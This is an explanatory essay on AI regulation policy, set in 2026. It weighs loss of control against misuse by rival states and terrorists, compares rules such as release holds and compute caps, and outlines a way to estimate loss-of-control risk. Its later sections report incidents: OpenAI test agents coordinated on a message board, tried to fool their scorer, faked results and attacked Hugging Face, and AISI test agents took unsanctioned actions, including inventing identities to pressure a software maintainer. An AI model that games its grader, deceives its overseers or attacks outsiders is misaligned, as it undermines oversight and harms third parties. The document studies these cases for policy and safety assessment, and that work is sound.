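# Lax or Strict AI Regulation: Weighing Loss of Control Against Misuse by Adversaries

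## The argument that both lax and strict AI rules are dangerous

AI regulation is the laws and official requirements that govern how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence systems. Governments disagree about how strict these requirements should be for the most capable systems. One fear is that lax rules will let companies build systems that nobody can control, and another is that strict rules will slow a country's own companies and leave the technology's advantages to hostile governments and terrorists. The dispute is sharpest in the United States, whose companies lead the field and whose government treats China as the main competitor.

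Set out as premises, the argument that both directions are dangerous goes like this:

1. Developers do not yet know how to make highly capable AI systems do reliably what people want, and competition pushes them to build such systems anyway.
2. Lax rules leave that pressure in place, so some developer may build a system it cannot control.
3. Strict rules bind only those whom the regulating government can reach. Careful companies at home are within reach; rival governments and terrorists mostly are not.
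4. Strict rules therefore slow the careful and not the hostile, who may end up with the stronger systems.
5. Loss of control and hostile use of advanced AI could each be catastrophic.
6. So a government takes on a catastrophic risk whichever way it moves its rules.

The conclusion is more modest than it tends to sound in political debate. It does not imply that the two risks are equally large, or that every tightening of the rules raises one risk as it lowers the other. A country with no rules and a country with a total ban could both be in serious danger, while some rule in between lowered both risks. Critics mostly dispute premise 4, though some reject premise 1 outright.

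### The terms of the dispute

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. For example, a company might have an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) run its servers, and the agent might copy itself onto outside machines where the engineers can neither find it nor switch it off. If the agent botched the job and an engineer shut it down, that would not be loss of control. Most fears of losing control stem from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. An agent meant to repair faulty software might instead aim only to pass the tests, and tamper with them to do so. This is misalignment but not yet loss of control, since people may notice and correct it.

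Misuse occurs when a person, group or state deliberately causes harm with an AI system that is following their instructions. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, some based in China, Russia and Iran, had used its model Claude for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud.

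A rival state is a government that competes with the regulating country and can build or obtain its own advanced AI. In most of this debate, the regulating country is the United States and the rival is China. A non-state actor is a terrorist group, criminal group or individual who must obtain AI built by others, such as a small cult that wants to spread a disease and subscribes to a commercial chatbot.

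Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can no longer restrict how people use it. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) mentions R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that organisations can download, run and adapt for themselves. Someone who steals private weights can use and alter the model just as freely.

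### What the main parties hold

Since early 2025, the Trump administration has emphasized the danger of strict rules over that of lax ones. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance (2025) said in his *Remarks* that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance did not name China in Paris, as VOA (2025) pointed out, though he warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who had turned AI software into a weapon. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote him more explicitly worrying that if America paused for safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

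The two law professors, both critics of the administration, also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth is unusual in this debate in acknowledging both dangers and ranking them, though the quoted passage includes no estimate of either.

President Trump comes closer to denying the first danger. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States leads China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary, without saying which, and complained of people "bringing up things that won't happen".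 The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the companies' concerns "a hoax". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, came closer to accepting both dangers. He told reporters that he wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", and also that the country must not lose its edge over China.

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that November, Trump conceded that AI has "some bad elements" but again rejected regulation, though news reports differ on what kind. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would leave room for domestic rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would leave much less room. Days before the speech, his Commerce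 Department had issued a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using American-designed chips through data centres in five other countries. The administration is therefore lax towards American developers and strict about what reaches China, so a single scale from "lax" to "strict" cannot describe its policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts both the premises and the conclusion of the argument. He writes that not building the technology either denies people its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he calls racing to build it "reckless". He runs one of the companies that any rule would bind, so he has an interest in the question. He had long tried to resolve the tension by building carefully and competing on safety, but by September 2026 he no longer thought that was enough. AI's growing role in building its own successors had sped up progress,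 and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei argues that how far a country can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology and policy, he supposed that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two sides were level, the country would have to fear both that the other side's systems were unsafe and that the other side would dominate it, a position in which, he said, "there are no options". This argument is useful because it turns a clash of principles into a question about the size of the lead, which someone could try to measure. But it assumes that the rival's pace would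 not change during those six months, which critics dispute.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected on different grounds. He suspected "regulatory capture", in which an established company seeks rules that hold back newer competitors, and he told firms frightened by their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. That advice has some force against a company that claims to be alarmed. It has less against premise 1, which concerns the pressure competitors put on one another, because a firm that stops alone does not stop the others.

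*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, treats AI as a matter of national security. It names three threats: "rival states, rogue actors, and uncontrolled AI systems". Against rival states it relies on deterrence, in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because the others could sabotage its AI projects. Against rogue actors it proposes nonproliferation on the model of nuclear materials, which means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and having companies detect and block malicious use. The third threat overlaps with the other two, because a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every other state.

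If a loss of control over AI in Beijing would also harm Americans, then an American rule that gave the lead to a less careful Chinese developer could raise the risk it was written to reduce. An American push for the lead could also raise that risk if it drove Chinese developers to cut corners on safety.

### The charge that the choice is a false one

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition is not a race, because it has no finish line. In their view, a lead is worth something "on the margin" but does not justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, chemicals and cars. They add that moving faster also speeds up rivals, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model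 four months later.

*The Conversation* argues that if Chinese developers depend on American models to train their own, American rules that slow American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the opposite belief, that a country gains security by giving up oversight. The blogger Scott Alexander takes a milder position in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He grants that rules and progress can conflict, but considers the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

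A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others. Alexander's claim would leave premise 4 true but unimportant. *The Conversation*'s would reverse the premise, at least for China. The o1 episode supports less than critics sometimes take from it. It shows that a follower can catch up quickly after a leader reveals what is possible, but not how fast the follower would advance without a leader.

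Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, might gain a permanent lead. They doubt this would happen, citing diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. But they published in May 2026, and four months later Amodei wrote that the process was starting across the industry. If it is, and if the gains compound, a lead becomes far more valuable than the critics allow. The danger of losing control also grows, since the systems would be changing faster than people could study them. Recursive self-improvement would therefore strengthen both halves of the argument, which is one reason people who agree about the technology can still disagree about the rules.

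Each camp also accuses the other of self-interest. Sacks alleges regulatory capture, while Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an industry using the story of a race with China to win lighter regulation and military contracts. The article accepts that some people who tell this story are sincere. Both accusations may well be partly true, but neither helps much in deciding whether a particular rule would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

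### Two kinds of adversary

The word "adversaries" joins two groups whose positions differ in almost every way that matters to a regulator. A rival state can train its own models, so a foreign rule need not stop it. It can also negotiate, match another country's restraint, exploit it, or hold back for fear of retaliation. A terrorist group can do little of this. It depends on what companies sell, what developers publish and what thieves can steal. (Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line a little differently and count small pariah states among the rogue actors. For judging a rule that makes sense, because a government that cannot build advanced AI has to get it the way a terrorist does.)

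A release hold would require a company to test a finished frontier model for six months before public release. A development limit would cap the computing power or automated research companies could use to build stronger models. If the United States adopted the development limit and China did not, China may gain ground. A terrorist who relies on American chatbots would gain nothing, and the tools available to him would improve more slowly than they would without the limit. The same rule could therefore help one adversary and hinder another, so a single judgment about its effect on "adversaries" would miss this difference.

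However, AI capabilities can spread between the two groups. Kumari, citing *Fortune*, reports that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads in the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. If Chinese developers pulled ahead and kept publishing their weights, anyone with enough hardware could run the leading models. Arbel and Tokson also warn that racing to build military AI could spread dangerous capabilities to non-state actors, as nuclear technology eventually spread to Pakistan and North Korea.

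| Danger | How a laxer rule could raise it | How a stricter rule could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers at home build systems faster than they learn to control them | A less careful rival takes the lead and loses control of its own systems |
| Misuse by a rival state | The rival copies or steals stronger models sooner | The rival catches up or overtakes while the leader waits |
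| Misuse by a non-state actor | Capable models reach the public with weak safeguards | Users turn to foreign open-weight models that the rule does not reach |

Every outcome in the table is possible, but the evidence for them is uneven. People who say strict rules help hostile actors are nearly always talking about China, as Trump and members of both parties in Congress do. Writers who worry about terrorists tend to see them as a danger of lax rules instead. *The Conversation* lists attacks by terrorist groups among the dangers of leaving AI unregulated, and nonproliferation, the answer that Hendrycks and colleagues give, is itself a set of restrictions. The argument in its usual form therefore uses the case about rival states to support a claim about terrorists, and the two need to be tested separately.

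An official or legislator considering a specific proposal would naturally start by specifying the rule, since a release hold and a development limit are both "strict" but act on different people. The next step is to estimate each danger with and without the rule, treating rival states and non-state actors separately. What a rival gains depends on whether it matches the restraint, ignores it or takes advantage of it, so the official has to predict that response before comparing the totals. If the comparison still shows one danger rising as another falls, the official then chooses safeguards that ease the conflict, such as better protection for model weights. Finally, because the estimates will soon be out of date, the official sets the conditions under which the rule tightens, loosens or lapses.

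## Specifying a rule: what it restricts and whom it binds

To judge a proposed rule, an official needs to know what it would stop companies from doing. Calling the rule "stricter" does not specify this. One strict rule might cap the computing power used to train a model. Another might leave training unrestricted but delay the model's sale, and a third might restrict neither but require companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. These rules would have quite different effects on a rival state and on a terrorist.

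Much of the public argument about AI regulation doesn't specify which rule is at issue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, an American trade group for technology companies, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. It also concerns state AI laws in general, a field in which legislators introduced 1,134 bills in 2025 alone, so it isn't evidence against a specific rule such as a six-month hold on frontier models.

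People on both sides often make the mistake of arguing about regulation in general while having one kind in mind. For example, Scott Alexander's view that safety rules barely affect the race with China is plausible for laws that make companies publish documents, but it doesn't apply to a cap on computing power, which would slow companies down on purpose.

### What a rule can restrict

A limit on development caps the computing power or automated research that goes into a new model. Once the model exists, a limit on internal use restricts what the company's staff may do with it, such as letting it write the company's code or run on machines with internet access. A limit on public release sets conditions for offering it to everyone.

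A rule can limit which customers may use a model. Anthropic voluntarily set such a limit for Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted it to trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026.

Rules about model weights come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. A limit on publication stops a developer from letting everyone download the weights, while a security requirement makes the developer protect them from theft. Export controls on chips bind the chip seller, not the AI developer. Reporting rules restrict almost nothing, since a company can carry on as before if it discloses its safety plans, tests or accidents.

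The table gives the effect each rule would probably have if companies complied and nothing else changed. The direction of each effect is inferred from who would gain or lose access to what, not measured.

| What the rule restricts | Loss of control at home | Misuse of domestic models by non-state actors | Rival's relative position | Tools available to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Lower: companies build fewer systems they cannot yet control | Lower: the models on sale improve more slowly | Stronger, unless the rival matches the limit or relies on the leader's models | Weaker over time: defensive tools improve more slowly too |
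| Internal use | Lower: engineers test a model before trusting it with company systems | Little change: outsiders had no access anyway | Somewhat stronger: the leader's research slows | Slightly weaker: later models arrive later |
| Public release | Slightly lower: testers find faults earlier, but the model may already run inside the company | Lower for as long as the delay lasts | Unclear: the leader loses sales, but the rival must wait to copy the model | Weaker, unless defenders get early access |
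| Access by user | Little change: the developer runs the model either way | Lower: attackers must pass checks, steal an account or use something else | Slightly weaker: copying through a customer account gets harder | Better for defenders with access, worse for those without |
| Publication of weights | Slightly lower: the developer can still withdraw a faulty model | Lower: nobody can download the model and strip out its safeguards | Unclear: the rival cannot build on the weights, but its own open models may win users | Weaker for those who need to run or study models on their own machines |
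| Security of weights | Lower: a model has more trouble copying itself out | Lower: thieves have more trouble getting in | Weaker: theft gets harder | Little change |
| Chip exports | Little direct change | Little change | Weaker, unless the rival smuggles, rents or makes enough chips | Little change at home |
| Reporting | Slightly lower: officials hear of near misses and can respond | Slightly lower: companies and police learn how attackers work | Little change, if sensitive details stay private | Slightly stronger: warnings reach them sooner |

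Guarding against one danger conflicts sharply with guarding against the other in some rows, and hardly at all in others. The conflict is sharpest for development, where the rule that best guards against loss of control also gives an unrestrained rival the most room to advance. Securing model weights creates no such conflict, because it makes theft harder for both foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs. People who warn that strict rules help China usually have something like the limits on development in mind.

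Some of the "little change" entries omit an indirect effect. If Amodei is right that a country can slow down only as far as its lead allows, chip controls that lengthen the lead also reduce the risk of losing control, but only if the country uses the extra time to work on safety.

### When an access limit could help a terrorist

Access limits normally hinder terrorists. If the chatbot company answers detailed questions about viruses only for verified laboratories, the cult with the subscription has to forge credentials, take over a laboratory's account or settle for a weaker tool.

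The limit alone does not leave the cult better off. Because the cult could already have used a foreign open-weight model before the limit, switching to one afterwards only cancels some or all of the limit's benefit. The cult gains from switching if the American company had been monitoring its customers' accounts and would have reported the cult, because nobody monitors a model that runs on the cult's own computer. The cult may also gain, more slowly, if ordinary customers tire of the checks and leave, and the developers of unrestricted models use the extra money to improve them.

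An access limit can also help attackers by denying defenders the tools they need. A hospital's security staff may need the same model that a hacker wants, since finding flaws to fix takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit. The limit gives the hacker an advantage if it shuts out the hospital while the hacker has a comparable tool from elsewhere.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tries to avoid this problem in cybersecurity. It directs officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

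### The release hold

Under the six-month release hold, a company that finishes a model on 1 January could not offer it to the public until 1 July. Until then, a terrorist with a subscription could use only the company's previous model. This delay is the clearest benefit of the hold. In July the terrorist would get the new model with whatever safeguards the testing had produced, so if the hold didn't lead to better safeguards, it would only delay the terrorist's access by six months.

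The hold does less to prevent loss of control than its supporters might expect, because the company could still use the model internally on 2 January to write code and help design its successor. Testing also carries some danger. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets in the summer of 2026 did so during one of OpenAI's own tests. A drafter could extend the hold to internal use, but that would make it a much stricter rule, close to a limit on development.

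The hold delays one kind of copying, because a Chinese developer cannot train its own model on the answers of an American model that it cannot query. Meanwhile, the American company earns nothing from public sales of the model, and a Chinese competitor may release its own at once. The American lead could shrink by as much as six months if one compares the best models available to the public in each country, but it may not shrink at all if one also counts models used inside companies and government agencies.

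Defenders would go six months without a better tool unless the rule gave them early access. Six months is also long by current American standards. Under an earlier draft of the June order, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to advanced models, but under the signed version it asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The release hold would be compulsory and last twice as long as the access period in the 90-day draft.

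### The development limit

The development limit is easier to write for computing power than for automated research, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. But what models can do may still vary under a fixed cap on operations.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ operations, and researchers find methods that reach a given level of ability with half the computing power. A company at the cap can then build a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁷ operations. After three such halvings, it can build one that would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ with the original methods. The cap still slows progress, because without it the company could combine the better methods with bigger runs, but a legislator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering it.

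Automated research is one source of such methods, which is the case for capping it too. But it is hard to define what the cap should cover. An AI system that designs and runs hundreds of training experiments overnight is clearly doing automated research, but an engineer who asks a model to repair one line of training code is arguably using it too. A rule that covered both would affect nearly every working hour at an AI company.

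If the development limit holds, it protects against loss of control better than the release hold does, because the dangerous system is built later or never. It also slows the tools of both terrorists and defenders, so its net effect on hacking, for example, depends on which side was gaining more from each new model. Its main drawback is in competition with the rival, because it stops or slows the American company's progress, while a release hold lets the company keep improving its models in private.

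Either rule must also specify what brings a company under it, since two bills with identical caps could bind very different sets of companies. A hold on every model sold in the United States would also make DeepSeek wait before selling there, though an American could still download its weights from a server abroad. A development limit on data centres in the United States would leave an American company free to train in another country. Applying the limit to American companies instead would close that gap but exempt foreign companies training in the United States.

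### Rules in force at the end of 2026

No major regulation in force in the European Union or the United States imposes either sample rule. The binding laws mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose what they find, and the federal measures aimed at American developers are voluntary.

| Rule | What it requires of frontier developers | Whom it covers | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
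| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, summarise risks from internal use | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
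| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Frontier developers; audit only above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Invites developers to give the government early access | Developers that volunteer | 2 June 2026 | None |
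| White House Accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six companies, by their own signature | 29 September 2026, with later milestones | None |

The European rules come closest to giving a regulator power over release, because the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The duties are heaviest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their weakness is that they apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover a system that a company uses only internally.

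The state laws cover internal use only through reporting requirements. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers both dangers at issue: expert-level help with weapons, such as biological ones, and a model evading the control of its developer or user, where either could result in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. In Illinois, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

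Illinois's yearly audit is new in American law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. The audit requirement does not apply until January 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the safety framework that large developers must write. Since each company writes its own framework, an auditor who checks compliance is largely checking whether the company keeps promises it chose to make.

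The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. A $3 million fine would do little to enforce a six-month release hold, because a company might earn that much from a new model within days.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed some protection against lawsuits for developers who chose to be certified by state-approved private bodies. Such a scheme offers an incentive without directly restricting anything. Its effect on loss of control or misuse would depend on how demanding the private bodies were.

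In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei distinguishes transparency laws from laws that can stop a release. Anthropic backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and disclosure would help legislators find out. He now wants outside testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block models that fail. That would be a public-release rule, and supporting SB 53 does not commit anyone to supporting it.

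### Voluntary federal measures

The June order let officials design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. Defense One instead describes the period as coming before publication. The order also expressly rules out reading the section on this framework as authority for compulsory licensing.

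The framework's scope is also narrow. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their advanced hacking capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, partly fills this gap because its existing agreements with major developers also cover biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge the new framework because the government kept it private after discussing it with the companies, as Nolan reported in August 2026 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

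Under the White House Accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI committed to monitoring their models during training as well as after release, and to making sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. On paper, this addresses loss of control more directly than the release hold would. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can hire its own assessor and agree on its own tests.

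The White House gave some of the missing detail after a meeting on 3 December. It announced that the signatories had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By that January date, they also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make compliance with the Accord easier to check, but a company that misses one still faces no fine.

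Companies could face legal pressure indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If an AI system caused serious damage, a plaintiff might cite the Accord as evidence of what its developer should have done. Companies already face political pressure. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

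Washington imposes binding restrictions on chips, but the permissions matter as much as the prohibitions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Summarizing American policy as "export controls on China" would leave out those approvals, as well as the overseas rentals that the department's November rule addresses.

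The state laws may not survive in their present form. The Trump administration has tried since December 2025 to override state AI laws through executive action, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. As first written, the leading House bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors is now rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stand. How much a new rule would add therefore depends on which state laws survive. A federal audit requirement might change little for the largest companies while the Illinois law stands, but it would be the only compulsory audit of its kind in the country if Congress or a court set that law aside.

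## Estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system

An official who knows what a rule restricts can go on to estimate how likely a loss of control is with the rule and without it. No AI system has yet escaped its developers and caused a catastrophe, so nobody can count past cases in the way an insurer counts house fires. An assessor can instead split the event into steps and estimate each one. Four things have to be true before a loss of control does serious harm:

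1. Capability: the system is able to do serious harm.
2. Tendency: it sometimes acts against its instructions or its developers' intentions.
3. Opportunity: it can reach people or computers that it could harm.
4. Failure to stop it: the people responsible do not notice and halt it in time.

The assessor estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then multiplies:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(tendency, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both) × P(not stopped, given all three)

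Suppose a new model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to do serious harm, a 10 per cent chance of ever being willing to do it against instructions, a 20 per cent chance of then getting the opportunity, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody stops it. These invented figures give a risk of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the four probabilities halves the risk, so a company that cannot make its models behave better can still reduce the risk by monitoring them more closely.

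The four probabilities are related, so it would be a mistake to estimate them independently. A model good enough at hacking to do serious harm is also better at breaking out of a test and covering its tracks. If those skills raise the chance that it gets an opportunity to 60 per cent and the chance that nobody stops it to 30 per cent, the overall risk rises ninefold to 0.9 per cent, even though the model is no more inclined to misbehave.

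### Evidence for each step

In a capability test, testers give a model a hard task, such as turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack, and count how often it succeeds. They often switch off the model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. A high score doesn't show that the model would do the same thing unasked. Scores may also be low only because the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

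Behaviour tests help estimate a model's tendency to misbehave. Testers invent a situation in which breaking the rules would help the model finish its task, and see whether it breaks them. Such tests cannot easily rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 runs without misbehaviour, the rate could still be close to 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 cases in a million uses. This bound applies to later use only if the tests resemble the work the model will do, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

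An assessor can gauge a model's opportunity to escape control by checking which networks and accounts it can access, though engineers can list only the routes they know about. Drills and detection times help the assessor judge whether anyone would stop the model.

Incident records are the only evidence that covers the whole chain at once, but they omit whatever nobody noticed and often don't identify the cause. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Such a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

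Developers also publish risk reports that combine all these kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers sabotage by the company's own models, drawing on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and tests before deployment. Such reports are valuable because the developer knows the most about how its models were trained. But the developer also has the most to lose from an alarming conclusion, and few outsiders have the access to check its reasoning.

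### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test it used, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and it intended each agent to work without contact with the other agents or the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of what followed to a research model it never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

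Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw could not be used for an attack. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the server workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

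OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, and says that the agents were looking for the solutions. METR, whose investigators read the agents' written reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had already found a way to produce the hidden data for any task. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the data, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat that check, which OpenAI had not set up.

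METR's reading is more worrying for an assessor, because agents that study how to fool their grader make tests in general less trustworthy, whereas stealing answers spoils only one test. METR found that agents had faked actions or results in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes it saw were small trials, though it could not rule out having missed better ones. When agents gave a reason for tampering with the record, it was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people.

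Neither account attributes any aim beyond the test to the agents. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's inquiry told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

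The rate of misbehaviour in the incident depends on which agents are counted. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The higher figure suggests how such agents behave once others are already misbehaving. Assessors need the lower figure to estimate how often that situation arises.

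METR also thinks the agents achieved more together than any one of them could have alone, even with much more time. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. A capability test that scores agents one at a time would therefore underestimate what they can do as a group.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages in training since May, and by 26 May an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. It took the service offline and closed the routes it knew of, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents found another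 way out the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

This was a partial and temporary loss of control under the definition used here. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for weeks before the responsible staff understood what was happening. The staff could then shut the agents down.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that no undisclosed redaction mattered to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse, so it provides little evidence about how the same models would act with more at stake.

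### Two more sets of incidents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own case later that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

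AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI does not think these conditions fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

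Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are rough because they come from so few runs of a single challenge, but they suggest that the tendency to take such actions varies a good deal between models under the same conditions.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the agents had already been active on the open internet for three days, since 25 July.

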